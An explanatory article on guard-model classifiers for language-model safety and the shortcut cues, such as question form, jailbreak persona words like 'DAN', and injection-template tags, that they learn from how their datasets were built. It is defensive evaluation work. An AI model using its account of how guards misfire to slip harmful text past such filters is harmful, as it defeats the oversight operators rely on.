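# Shortcut cues that guard models learn from how their training data was built

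## What guard models are and how a shortcut misleads them

A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt to a language model, or a response from one, as harmful or harmless. Companies that offer chatbots and other language model products run guards as a separate filter around the main model. When a guard flags a text, the system can block it, log it, or send it to a slower check or a human reviewer. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training methods are not robust enough to rely on alone. A separate guard is also practical because an operator can update and recalibrate it without changing the main model, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on an open guard, mentions.

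A guard learns from labelled texts. A dataset's construction pipeline is the procedure for writing, collecting, filtering and labelling its texts. Red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, write some of the texts, and language models generate many more. Others come from logs of real chats or from jailbreak templates, which are reusable wordings meant to get a model past its safety training. Each method leaves its own marks on the texts. Any such surface property is called a cue, and it can be a word, the text's length, its phrasing, or a persona marker that tells the model to play a character. If a cue appears mostly in the harmful training texts, a guard can get most labels right by detecting the cue, whether or not the cue has anything to do with harm.

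### Placement and kinds

An input guard reads the prompt before the main model does, and an output guard reads the response. Some responses look harmful only when read with their prompts. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic replaced an input guard and an output guard with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt while the main model is still writing. Human red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which cost about 50% more to run.

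The most common kind of guard is a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task). *Llama Guard*, by Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta, set the pattern. Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the researchers used three quarters of these to train a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The model's input consists of a list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The guard writes either "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with the relevant categories. The probability it assigns to that first word serves as a score, so an operator can adjust the threshold for flagging content.

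Later guards of this kind widened the task. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained one model to judge whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. They separate refusal from harm because a reply to "How to kill a Python process?" is harmless whether the assistant explains the command or wrongly refuses. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. It also adds a streaming version that judges a response as it appears, one token (a word or part of one) at a time.

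Small text classifiers do a similar job with far fewer parameters. Prompt Guard, which Meta introduced in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 86 million. It flags jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in third-party material such as a web page. The classifier in *Semalith v1.4* (2026) has 184 million parameters and takes 11.6 milliseconds per text, but it cuts off the end of prompts longer than a thousand characters.

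A probe is smaller still. It is a classifier trained on the main model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token as it reads. The simplest version learns one weight for each number in the list, and its score is

σ((w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b),

where xⱼ is the activation list for token j, w the learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A score above a chosen threshold flags the text. Because the main model computes its activations anyway, a probe costs very little. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives 50 to 90 milliseconds for a separate guard of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 4 extra milliseconds for a probe that shares the main model's pass.

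Google runs probes in its public Gemini models. Kramár and colleagues also tested a system in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a full language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. Probes take little compute, but defects in their training data still affect them. Those trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

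### How to measure a guard

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the guard labels correctly.

Precision and accuracy depend on how common harmful texts are in the test set, while recall and the false positive rate do not. For example, a guard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% has a precision of 95% when half the texts are harmful, but 15% when one in a hundred is.

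F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), an average that falls closer to the lower of the two. It is the usual headline number for guards, but two guards with similar F1 scores can behave very differently in use. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) tested six guards on six benchmarks. On ORBench, a benchmark for over-refusal, ShieldGemma 9B reached an F1 of 56.0 and WildGuard 56.9. ShieldGemma had a recall of 59.7% and a precision of 52.7%, so it missed about two in five harmful prompts. WildGuard caught 99.2% of harmful prompts, but its precision was 39.9%, so most of the prompts it flagged were harmless. Because F1 can hide such differences, *HaloGuard 1.0* also reports the false positive rate and the false negative rate (100% minus recall).

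All of these figures assume a fixed threshold, but AUC does not. It is the probability that the guard scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUC includes thresholds that nobody would use, it can understate how much performance drops at a practical one. In the benchmark of *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, ShieldGemma's AUC was 0.99 against ordinary harmless instructions and between 0.76 and 0.86 against harmless prompts with alarming words in them. At a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, recall fell from 80–95% to 15–31%.

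### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem in general terms. Many decision rules can fit a set of training data. Some of them also work on fresh samples drawn in the same way, which is what a standard test measures, and fewer still work on data from elsewhere. A shortcut is a rule that passes the standard test but fails on data from elsewhere, where the intended rule still works. For a guard model, a shortcut is a cue that the classifier uses because it predicts the label in the training data, though it does not make a text harmful.

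One demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could separate them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position, and all three rules fit the training pictures equally well. The network learned to use position, so it did no better than guessing when the objects appeared in other positions.

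Geirhos and colleagues recount a medical case that is closer to the situation of guards. A network detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess the diagnosis fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. A guard can similarly learn to recognise which dataset a text came from. If one pipeline produces mostly harmful texts, any trace of that pipeline predicts the label. More data does not help much. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even large real-world datasets usually contain many opportunities for such shortcuts.

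Language researchers had already seen this problem in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that these models were only checking whether every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. That rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. But in MNLI, the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it, so a model that adopted it would still be right on most of those examples.

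The three researchers built a test set, HANS, in which the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it give the wrong answer on half the items. BERT, then a leading model, scored 84% on the MNLI test. On the HANS items where the rules mislead, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three rules respectively, where chance is 50%. After retraining with 30,000 added examples built like those in HANS, it got nearly all of these items right, so the model could learn the distinction, but the original data had too few examples that required it.

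Tasawong and colleagues applied the idea to guard models. They began by observing that harmless prompts in WildGuard's training data tend to be questions, while harmful ones tend to be commands.

### An invented example

Suppose a guard flags every prompt that opens by telling the model to play a character, and no others. Dataset A takes its harmful prompts from jailbreak templates, which mostly begin with such a line, and its harmless prompts from a list of everyday questions. Dataset B's harmful prompts are blunt requests that people typed, and its harmless prompts come from chat logs with plenty of innocent role-play. Each dataset has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts; all the numbers in this example are invented.

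| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with the cue | 900 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts with the cue | 50 | 300 |
| Recall | 90% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 30% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 40% |
| F1 | 92.3% | 26.7% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 45% |
| AUC (ties count as half) | 0.925 | 0.45 |

On A, the guard labels 900 harmful and 950 harmless prompts correctly, or 1,850 out of 2,000. On B, it labels 200 harmful and 700 harmless prompts correctly, and this total of 900 is worse than random guessing.

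Suppose the developer has only dataset A and sets aside a random quarter of it for testing, as Inan and colleagues did with the data for Llama Guard. The test set holds about 250 harmful prompts, about 225 of them with the cue, and about 250 harmless ones, 12 or 13 of them with the cue. A random split leaves the cue, and anything else the pipeline put into the data, at about the same rates in both parts. Measured accuracy will therefore be close to 92.5%, within about two points nineteen times out of twenty. A bigger test set would only bring it closer to 92.5%, not move it towards 45%.

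A second guard that does judge what the user wants is right 92.5% of the time on either dataset. The two guards get the same score on the test quarter of A, so the developer has no grounds for preferring one. On dataset B, the second guard scores 47.5 points higher. Pooling many datasets before the random split does not solve the problem either, because some contain only harmful or only harmless examples. Any feature that identifies such a dataset also reveals the label, as Fomin (2026) explains in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

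### Other reasons why accuracy falls

A drop in a guard's score from one dataset to another does not prove that it relies on a shortcut, because datasets differ in more than their cues. Datasets define harm differently. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version can treat "controversial" texts as unsafe (strict) or as safe (loose). According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, switching the same guard from strict to loose raises its F1 on the ToxicChat benchmark from 68.9 to 82.8 but lowers it on the Aegis benchmark from 91.4 to 76.0. Labels may also be unreliable. The annotators of WildGuard's test set agreed only moderately on which prompts were harmful (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 full agreement), and HaloGuard's developers, who have an interest in the answer, judged most of their guard's apparent misses to be mislabelled test items. The new inputs may be harder. Rao and colleagues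 found that open guards coped decently with direct requests but struggled with jailbreaks. The new dataset may also cover a kind of harm that the guard was never meant to catch. *Semalith v1.4* beat Llama Guard 3 on all seven tests of prompt injection and disguised attacks but lost to it on five of six tests of general harm. Finally, a smaller share of harmful texts lowers precision and F1 even if the guard behaves exactly as before.

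Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of precision across all levels of recall, was 0.945 on its own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat. Shortcuts could account for part of that drop, but the two sets also use different definitions of harm, as Inan and colleagues stress, and these possible causes are hard to separate. Fomin measured performance drops across a benchmark of 18 datasets and also declines to claim that shortcuts cause them.

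The pattern of the errors is better evidence of a shortcut than their number. In the invented dataset B, all 300 false alarms carry the cue and all 800 missed prompts lack it. A disagreement over definitions alone would be unlikely to produce such a clean split. McCoy and colleagues reasoned similarly when they asked whether HANS was just too difficult. Crowdworkers did find it harder, scoring 76% on HANS against 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. But they did about equally well whether the right answer was "follows" (75%) or "does not follow" (77%). The models were nearly always right when the answer was "follows" and, in most cases, wrong more than 90% of the time when it was "does not follow".

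## Trace where each dataset came from and list its cues

Most guard models learn from several datasets, and the papers that introduced those datasets are the place to start looking for cues. It helps to note who wrote each dataset's harmful texts, who wrote the harmless ones, what instructions each group had, and who or what assigned the labels. If any of these details differ between the harmful and harmless texts, the texts themselves are likely to differ in ways unrelated to harm.

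The cues on this list are only possible shortcuts. A cue that predicts the label in the data is a shortcut only if the guard uses it, and *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) warns against treating the correlation as proof that it does. A capable guard may ignore the cue, or the cue may carry real information about risk.

### Human red-team sets

Anthropic has published transcripts of red-teamers' attacks, and also HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations between people and an AI assistant. HH-RLHF has one part about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. A developer who needs harmless prompts to contrast with the attacks can take them from the helpfulness part, where people ask for ordinary help.

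Rao and colleagues did this for WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard model. It includes 9,491 prompts from the two Anthropic collections, some of which came through other teams' datasets, and GPT-4 labelled them. The helpfulness part supplied 6,000 of the 7,361 harmless prompts, and 1,997 of the 2,130 harmful ones come from a selection of HH-RLHF compiled by the makers of the Aegis guards.

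A rule that used only a prompt's source, labeling it harmless if it came from the helpfulness part and harmful otherwise, would be right on 8,130 of the 9,491 prompts, or 86%. Always answering "harmless" would be right on 78%. A guard cannot see the source, but it can probably infer much of it from tone and subject, because people who want help with an ordinary task write differently from people who are trying to provoke a model. This is less of a problem in the Aegis selection, because its 1,997 harmful and 1,102 harmless prompts come from the same collection.

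Attack contests also produce red-team data. The security company Lakera published Mosscap, which contains about 224,000 attempts to get a secret password out of a chatbot. LLMail, from a Microsoft challenge, contains emails with instructions planted in them for an AI assistant. Every contestant is an attacker, so these datasets contain no harmless texts, and the developer has to get those from another source.

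### Prompts written by language models

GPT-4 wrote both halves of the direct prompts in WildGuardMix, but from different instructions. For the harmful half, Rao and colleagues listed narrow topics, such as body shaming, under each category of harm. For each topic, they asked GPT-4 to write three requests that a language model should refuse, as specific and realistic as possible. They then removed near-duplicates.

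For the harmless half, they wanted prompts that look harmful but are not, along with prompts on sensitive but safe topics. For the first kind, they told GPT-4 that a harmless request may contain alarming words and gave one example: "How do I smash a ball in tennis?" GPT-4 seems to have copied the example's question form as well as its point. All eight harmless prompts that Rao and colleagues print as samples are questions, including "How do I build a bridge in business relationships with my clients?"

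This probably explains the split between questions and commands that Tasawong and colleagues noticed. They found that the five items most strongly tied to the harmless label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", while words such as "Write" and "Create" were tied to the harmful label. Other datasets lack this pattern. Words typical of WildGuardMix's harmless prompts make up 33% of the words in those prompts, but only 4% in the harmless half of JailbreakBench, a set of direct requests. In XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, they make up 29% of the words in the harmless half and 36% in the harmful half.

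If the instructions caused the pattern, it should also appear in other datasets generated with them. *Granite Guardian* (2024), the report on another open guard model, gives prompt-generation instructions that match WildGuard's almost word for word. Its synthetic data may therefore contain the same cues, although this is a guess based on the instructions rather than a count of the prompts.

WildGuardMix handles jailbreaks better. Its adversarial prompts come from a procedure with the name WildTeaming:

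1. OpenAI's moderation service picks out potentially harmful messages from two large chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.
2. GPT-4 separates what each user wanted from the tactics the user tried, such as a fictional frame.
3. The procedure draws between two and seven tactics at random and rewrites a direct prompt with them.

Rao and colleagues applied the third step to both harmful and harmless prompts. By their counts, the training data has 15,778 harmful prompts of this kind and 15,750 harmless ones, so the mere presence of a jailbreak tactic doesn't predict the label. The direct prompts, which use no tactic, are less balanced, with 16,513 harmful and 6,017 harmless, so among the generated prompts the absence of a tactic is a weak sign of harm.

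WildJailbreak is a sister dataset to WildGuardMix and also has both direct and adversarial prompts among its harmful and harmless examples. It is a poor independent check on a guard trained on WildGuardMix. As *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges, both datasets draw on WildChat, so the guard may do well on WildJailbreak because the style is familiar. Filtering WildJailbreak for prompts with little wording and no attack strategy in common with WildGuardMix left 412. The share of harmful prompts in WildJailbreak depends on which file a developer downloads. Rao and colleagues drew 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts from its validation set, while 90.5% of the 2,210 WildJailbreak prompts in Fomin's benchmark are malicious.

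Text generated by a language model has recognizable habits, whatever the instruction. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, models tend to write about one length band longer than requested, and their prompts are more grammatically uniform and explicit than real traffic. These habits predict the harmful label when a model writes only the harmful examples and people write the harmless ones. If a model writes both, the habits should appear in both classes and be much less useful as a shortcut. HaloGuard's developers adjusted the requested lengths to compensate and gave the generator real prompts as style examples.

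They also created such a cue by mistake when they translated only the harmful prompts in an early version of their data. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese translation of "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. They fixed this by translating the harmless prompts as well. Translation introduced other flaws too. For example, one model answered in Swahili that it could not help, and an English keyword filter missed the refusal, so it entered the data labeled as harmless.

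Guards that judge responses can also learn the wording of refusals as a shortcut, which *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines. For most of WildGuardMix's responses, Rao and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling a model either to comply or to refuse.

### Jailbreak templates wrapped around a request

Many of the public jailbreak templates date from 2023, when ChatGPT users traded them online. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and two open datasets. They classed 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly based on users' own tags, and the other 13,735 as regular prompts. Three people who labelled a sample of 400 agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.925), so the labels seem reliable.

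However, jailbreaks and regular prompts are spread very unevenly across the sources. Shen and colleagues labeled everything on the website JailbreakChat a jailbreak. On another site, AIPRM, they counted a prompt as a jailbreak if its title, description or text contained the word "jailbreak", which made a trigger word part of the label's definition. By their counts, five of the 14 sources supplied only jailbreaks, 573 in all, or 41% of the jailbreaks in the dataset. AIPRM and a third site, FlowGPT, supplied 89% of the regular prompts.

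Jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the average for regular prompts (about 370). They also grew longer over the year, so the strength of length as a cue depends on the collection date. Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 11 families with at least nine members. Average length in these families ranged from 328 tokens, below the regular average, to 1,122.

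Persona markers are more consistent. In the best-known family, users tell ChatGPT to become "DAN", short for "do anything now". Typical words in these prompts include "dan", "character" and "tokens" (DAN loses imaginary tokens for refusing). In another family, users announce a "developer mode", and in the one with the shortest prompts, they introduce an amoral AI named Anarchy. But when Shen and colleagues mapped all the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to a group of regular prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A guard that learned to flag personas from this collection would also flag many of those regular prompts.

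In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) show that vocabulary alone can distinguish most jailbreaks from regular prompts. They combined Shen's prompts with 78 more from a source that contains only jailbreaks. A classifier using only weighted word counts reached an AUC of 0.987, and a fine-tuned BERT reached 0.997. The most common keywords in the jailbreaks were "chatgpt" (237 occurrences), "ai" (133) and "openai" (107). Lower on the list were "dan" (62), "character" (55) and "ethics" (44). "ChatGPT" is also common in regular prompts, but "OpenAI" appears mostly in jailbreaks, perhaps because the templates include arguments against the company's policy.

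Words such as "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" do not make a request harmful, and a guard that relies on them is fitted to the period when its training data was collected. On FlowGPT, where users name the model that a prompt is for, about 90% of the jailbreaks targeted GPT-3.5. An attack on another company's product need not mention either word.

The cues get stronger when researchers build a large dataset from a few templates. To test chatbots, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 forbidden questions for each of 13 scenarios, put each of the 390 questions into 55 templates, and asked everything five times, for a total of 107,250 samples. If a developer used these texts as the harmful half of a training set and plain questions as the harmless half, each template would appear 390 times, not counting repeats, and the guard could get the labels right by memorising 55 openings. A ten-word question in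 a template of average length makes up about 2% of the text, so the harmful request would have little influence on what the guard learns. OpenAI's usage policy at the time also forbade some scenarios that are hardly harmful in themselves, such as legal opinions and political lobbying. For those questions, the template would be nearly the only difference from the harmless half.

Templates also leave marks in data for guards that supervise AI agents. AgentDojo tests agents that use tools such as email while an attacker plants instructions in the material they read. Its attack templates put the planted text between two tags containing the word "INFORMATION". Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined 1,220 steps from such runs and found the tags in the history of all 352 unsafe steps, but only 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that flags every step with the tags in its history has 100% recall and a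 37% false positive rate. When they also required the next action to start with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete", recall fell to 97% and F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.80.

These tags are a partly useful cue because they mark a passage as coming from outside, which is relevant to whether the agent should obey it. Their exact spelling is irrelevant, and a different attacker would not use it.

Position in the prompt can also be a shortcut cue. In Fomin's benchmark, every prompt from BIPIA, a dataset of documents with planted instructions, has the instruction at the end. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that language models fine-tuned to resist such attacks go from rejecting under 10% of harmless tasks to rejecting as much as 90% when the task comes late in the prompt. Those were main models, not guards, so the position cue is still only a suspicion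 for guards.

### Chat logs

In a chat log, the same population of users writes both the harmful and the harmless texts, on the same website and for their own purposes. This removes most of the cues described so far. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) randomly sampled first messages to the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, from two weeks in spring 2023. After cleaning, the dataset had 10,166 messages, of which 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreak attempts.

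The labelling process can also introduce cues. Four researchers labelled ToxicChat, but they did not read every message. They first screened 7,599 messages with Google's Perspective API, a tool that scores comments for rudeness or hostility, and accepted 4,668 as non-toxic because they scored below about 0.04. A politely worded harmful request could pass this screen, so polite wording could in principle become a cue for the harmless label. The effect is probably small, because in a trial the screen missed only one of 48 toxic messages.

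The logs in WildGuardMix are more likely to contain shortcut cues. Rao and colleagues took 1,888 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, half labeled harmful and half harmless by OpenAI's moderation service. Lin and colleagues found that the 2023 version of the service caught only 11.7% of toxic messages in ToxicChat, though 84.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic. If it did equally badly on the other logs, the prompts labeled harmful are those with blatant wording, and some harmful prompts with milder wording are labeled harmless. A guard trained on these labels would learn to make the same mistakes. However, these prompts are only about 2% of the training data.

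Lin and colleagues also trained a small language model on six older toxicity datasets, made up largely of social media posts and generated text. On ToxicChat, it reached an F1 of 42.7 and caught 5.1% of the jailbreaks. The same model trained on ToxicChat's training half reached an F1 of 72.1 and caught 83.5%. Part of the gap is probably due to the form of the text, since people on social media state their views while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. The rest may come from different definitions of toxicity.

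Logs contain few harmful texts. ToxicChat has roughly 720 toxic messages, about 180 of them jailbreaks. A developer who wants tens of thousands for training has to add harmful texts from another pipeline, and the difference between the two sources then becomes a cue.

### Datasets with only one label

The strongest cues come from datasets whose examples are all harmful or all harmless, because a header, topic or punctuation habit that reveals the dataset also reveals the label.

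Fomin's benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets, after merging two closely related sets. Eleven of these datasets, which supply 61% of the prompts, are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless. The six malicious ones are AdvBench, HarmBench, InjecAgent, LLMail, Mosscap and a small multilingual set of jailbreaks. The five harmless ones include emails from the energy company Enron and two sets of ordinary instructions, Dolly and OpenOrca.

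Even in the six mixed datasets, a prompt's source is still a strong cue to its label, partly because two of them are over 90% malicious. Based on the sizes and label shares that Fomin gives, a classifier that always guessed the more common label in each prompt's source dataset would be right about 90% of the time.

A classifier can also easily identify which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into simpler features, and a classifier trained on those features identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts. Among the 50 features with the most weight in the corresponding harm classifier, Fomin flagged 14 as dependent on a particular dataset. Eleven of those 14 traced back to three of the all-malicious datasets, including six to Mosscap.

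Fixed formats make it trivial to identify which dataset a prompt came from. All the Mosscap prompts in the benchmark begin with the same system prompt, which gives the assistant a secret password and forbids the assistant to reveal it. Gandalf, the related set that Fomin merged with Mosscap, has the same system prompt. A guard could flag all 10,114 prompts by recognising this opening, even though the operator, not the attacker, wrote it. The guard would then also flag harmless questions to the same assistant, such as one about the weather.

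Emails in this benchmark can be attacks or harmless, but the style of the header reveals which. The LLMail prompts, all attacks, always have the form "Subject:" followed by "Body:", while the Enron emails, all harmless, have different headers and formatting. InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents, has a similar defect. Each of its 1,054 prompts contains a tool's reply with an instruction planted in it, and the set has no replies without one.

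Wording, like format, can identify a dataset. Researchers reported in February 2026 that AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests, overuse openly incriminating wording, which real users with bad intentions have good reason to avoid.

Sometimes the information that gives away the label is in a dataset's metadata rather than its text. AgentHarm, another test of agents, keeps its harmful and harmless tasks in separate subsets. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that in a dataset of 731 steps from AgentHarm runs, the subset name determines every label. A guard may not see that name, so the name does not by itself create a shortcut. But the harmful runs average 7.29 recorded steps and the harmless ones 1.65, so a guard that reads a run's history could learn to use its length as a cue.

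### Cues by pipeline

In this table, M marks an entry that a source counted or documented in the data, and I marks an entry inferred from how people built the data. In the last column, the mark applies to the claim that such a dataset lacks the cue.

| Pipeline | Cue | Label it predicts | Kind of dataset that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-team set with harmless prompts from a helpfulness collection | Tone and subject of an ordinary request for help (I) | Harmless | Logs in which one group of users wrote both halves, such as ToxicChat (I) |
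| Attack contest | Shared system prompt with a password, as in Mosscap and Gandalf (M) | Harmful | Attacks that users typed into an ordinary chatbot (I) |
| Prompts by a language model | Question form (M) | Harmless | Sets with few question words in the harmless half, such as JailbreakBench, or with many in both halves, such as XSTest (M) |
| Prompts by a language model | Commands such as "Write" or "Create" (M) | Harmful | Sets whose harmless half also consists of instructions (I) |
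| Prompts by a language model in one half only | Longer and tidier text (M for the habit, I for the link to a label) | The label of the generated half | Sets in which the same model wrote both halves to the same length and style (I) |
| Machine translation of the harmful half only | Non-Latin script (M) | Harmful | Sets with translations of both halves (M) |
| Jailbreak templates | Length, 555 tokens on average against about 370 (M) | Harmful | Sets that apply the same templates to harmless requests (I) |
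| Jailbreak templates | Personas and words such as "DAN", "developer mode" and "OpenAI" (M) | Harmful | Sets with jailbreak tactics in both halves, such as WildGuardMix (M for tactics, I for the words) |
| Attack templates for agents | Tags with the word "INFORMATION" (M) | Harmful | Attacks from a different template (I) |
| Planted instructions in documents | Late position in the prompt (M in BIPIA, I as a cue for guards) | Harmful | Sets that vary the position and also put harmless requests last (I) |
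| Chat logs with automatic labels | Wording that the moderation tool reacts to (I) | Harmful | Logs that people labelled without a screen (I) |
| Any dataset with one label | Fixed format, such as LLMail's "Subject" and "Body" or Enron's headers (M) | The dataset's only label | Sets with harmful and harmless texts in the same format (I) |

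## Count which words predict the label

A dataset's history suggests which words might be cues, and a count shows whether those words do predict the label. Tasawong and colleagues ran such a count on the training data of two guards, WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, and then tested whether the guards rely on the words. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Score every word in a guard's training data by how strongly it goes with each label.
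2. Keep the 100 highest-scoring words for each label.
3. Give the guard meaningless lists of these words and see how it labels them.
4. Measure how common the words are in other test sets, and compare this with the guard's scores there.

Steps 1 and 2 need only the data, so a developer can do them before training anything.

### Local mutual information

The score in step 1 is local mutual information (LMI):

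LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y|w) / p(y))

Here w is a word and y is a label. The counts include every occurrence of every word and punctuation mark in the training texts. p(w, y) is the share of all these occurrences that are w in texts with label y. p(y|w) is the share of w's occurrences that are in texts with label y, and p(y) is the share of all occurrences that are in those texts. If w is equally common in harmful and harmless texts, p(y|w) equals p(y) and the score is zero.

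In a hypothetical dataset of a million words, half come from harmful texts, so p(y) is 0.5. A frequent word occurs 25,000 times, 20,000 of them in harmful texts. Its p(w, y) is 0.02 and its p(y|w) is 0.8, so its LMI is 0.02 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.0094. A rare word occurs 1,000 times, always in harmful texts. It predicts the label perfectly, but its LMI is only 0.001 × ln(1/0.5), or about 0.0007. The frequent word scores more than 13 times as high because p(w, y) grows with every occurrence in a harmful text, while the logarithm cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, in this dataset.

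LMI favors frequent words deliberately. A ranking by p(y|w) alone would put many rare words at the top by chance, since a word that occurs only once always predicts its label perfectly. Schuster, Shah and colleagues chose LMI for this reason in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), when they examined FEVER, a dataset of claims for fact-checking. Annotators had written false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation, and the top word pair for the "refuted" label was "did not". But "to be" ranked above "unable to", even though only 50% of the occurrences of "to be" were in refuted claims, compared with 88% for "unable to". *AmbiFC* (2021), which applies LMI to another fact-checking dataset, also counts only word pairs that occur more than 50 times.

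The top of an LMI list therefore tends to hold words with little content. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, found mostly function words, negations, punctuation and numbers there. WildGuard's lists are similar. Besides the question words and commands already mentioned, they include "the", "of", "to" and "that", which go with the harmful label. These function words probably reflect the same split between questions and commands, because a detailed instruction to write something needs more of them than a short question does.

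### Cues that a word count misses

A rare cue gets a low LMI even if the guard learns it. For example, a jailbreak persona's name that appears once in each of 1% of the training prompts could perfectly predict the label and still rank far below "the".

A word count doesn't measure length, layout or position, and it understates cues that are spread over many words, because each word gets only part of the score. For example, *When Refusal Looks Safe* reports that 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix are refusals, and that all of those refusals are labeled harmless. A word count would divide this pattern among "sorry", "cannot", "unable" and so on. Counting refusals directly would show the whole pattern, but someone has to think of doing so.

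Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate that part in *UNMASK*. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The program then keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. A pattern can be a length threshold or a number of list items, which word and short-phrase counts cannot express. When they applied this to RewardBench 2, a collection of better and worse AI responses, nine of the ten strongest patterns in one subset concerned length, formatting or other features besides vocabulary.

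They also compared it with a word count on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of certain groups of people are a known false cue for toxicity. The top ten words, ranked by a statistic related to LMI, were all insults, and none referred to any of the eight groups. The proposed patterns covered six of the groups. Insults are real evidence of toxicity, so the word count had missed the false cue. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that patterns written in code are also limited, because topic and style are hard to express as a true-or-false rule. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset can pick up some differences in topic and style.

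### Check that the guard uses the words

Even a very strong cue may go unused. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the sentence pairs of MNLI. In one pattern they found, the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high for these pairs as for others, yet neither model relied on the pattern. Of the ten patterns they tested, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Two guards trained on the same data may also differ in which cues they use, so each needs its own check.

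Tasawong and colleagues built test prompts by stringing together 1 to 100 random words from a guard's harmful-associated list. One prompt began "controversial target from against". Because these prompts contain no request, the researchers counted them as harmless and any flag as a false alarm. For comparison, they made strings of random words from the model's vocabulary. With both WildGuard and NemoGuard, false alarms generally rose with the number of harmful-associated words and were more common than with random words. Harmless-associated words led the guards to miss some harmful prompts, and this effect was stronger for NemoGuard.

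So the words can affect the label without a sentence around them. It is less clear how much this matters for real prompts, because users don't write strings of isolated words and guards haven't been trained to handle them. *When Refusal Looks Safe* also objects that adding many associated words may change a text's meaning or provide real evidence for the label. For example, a string full of words about threats and discrimination might deserve some suspicion.

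The comparison with random words is also imprecise, because a model's vocabulary includes word fragments and foreign words. Random picks from it therefore differ from the words that predict the label in more than their link to the label. Ordinary English words with similar frequency and an LMI near zero would be a better control. Testing words that name harms separately from words such as "Write", "Create" and "that" would also help, because false alarms on the second group would be much harder to defend.

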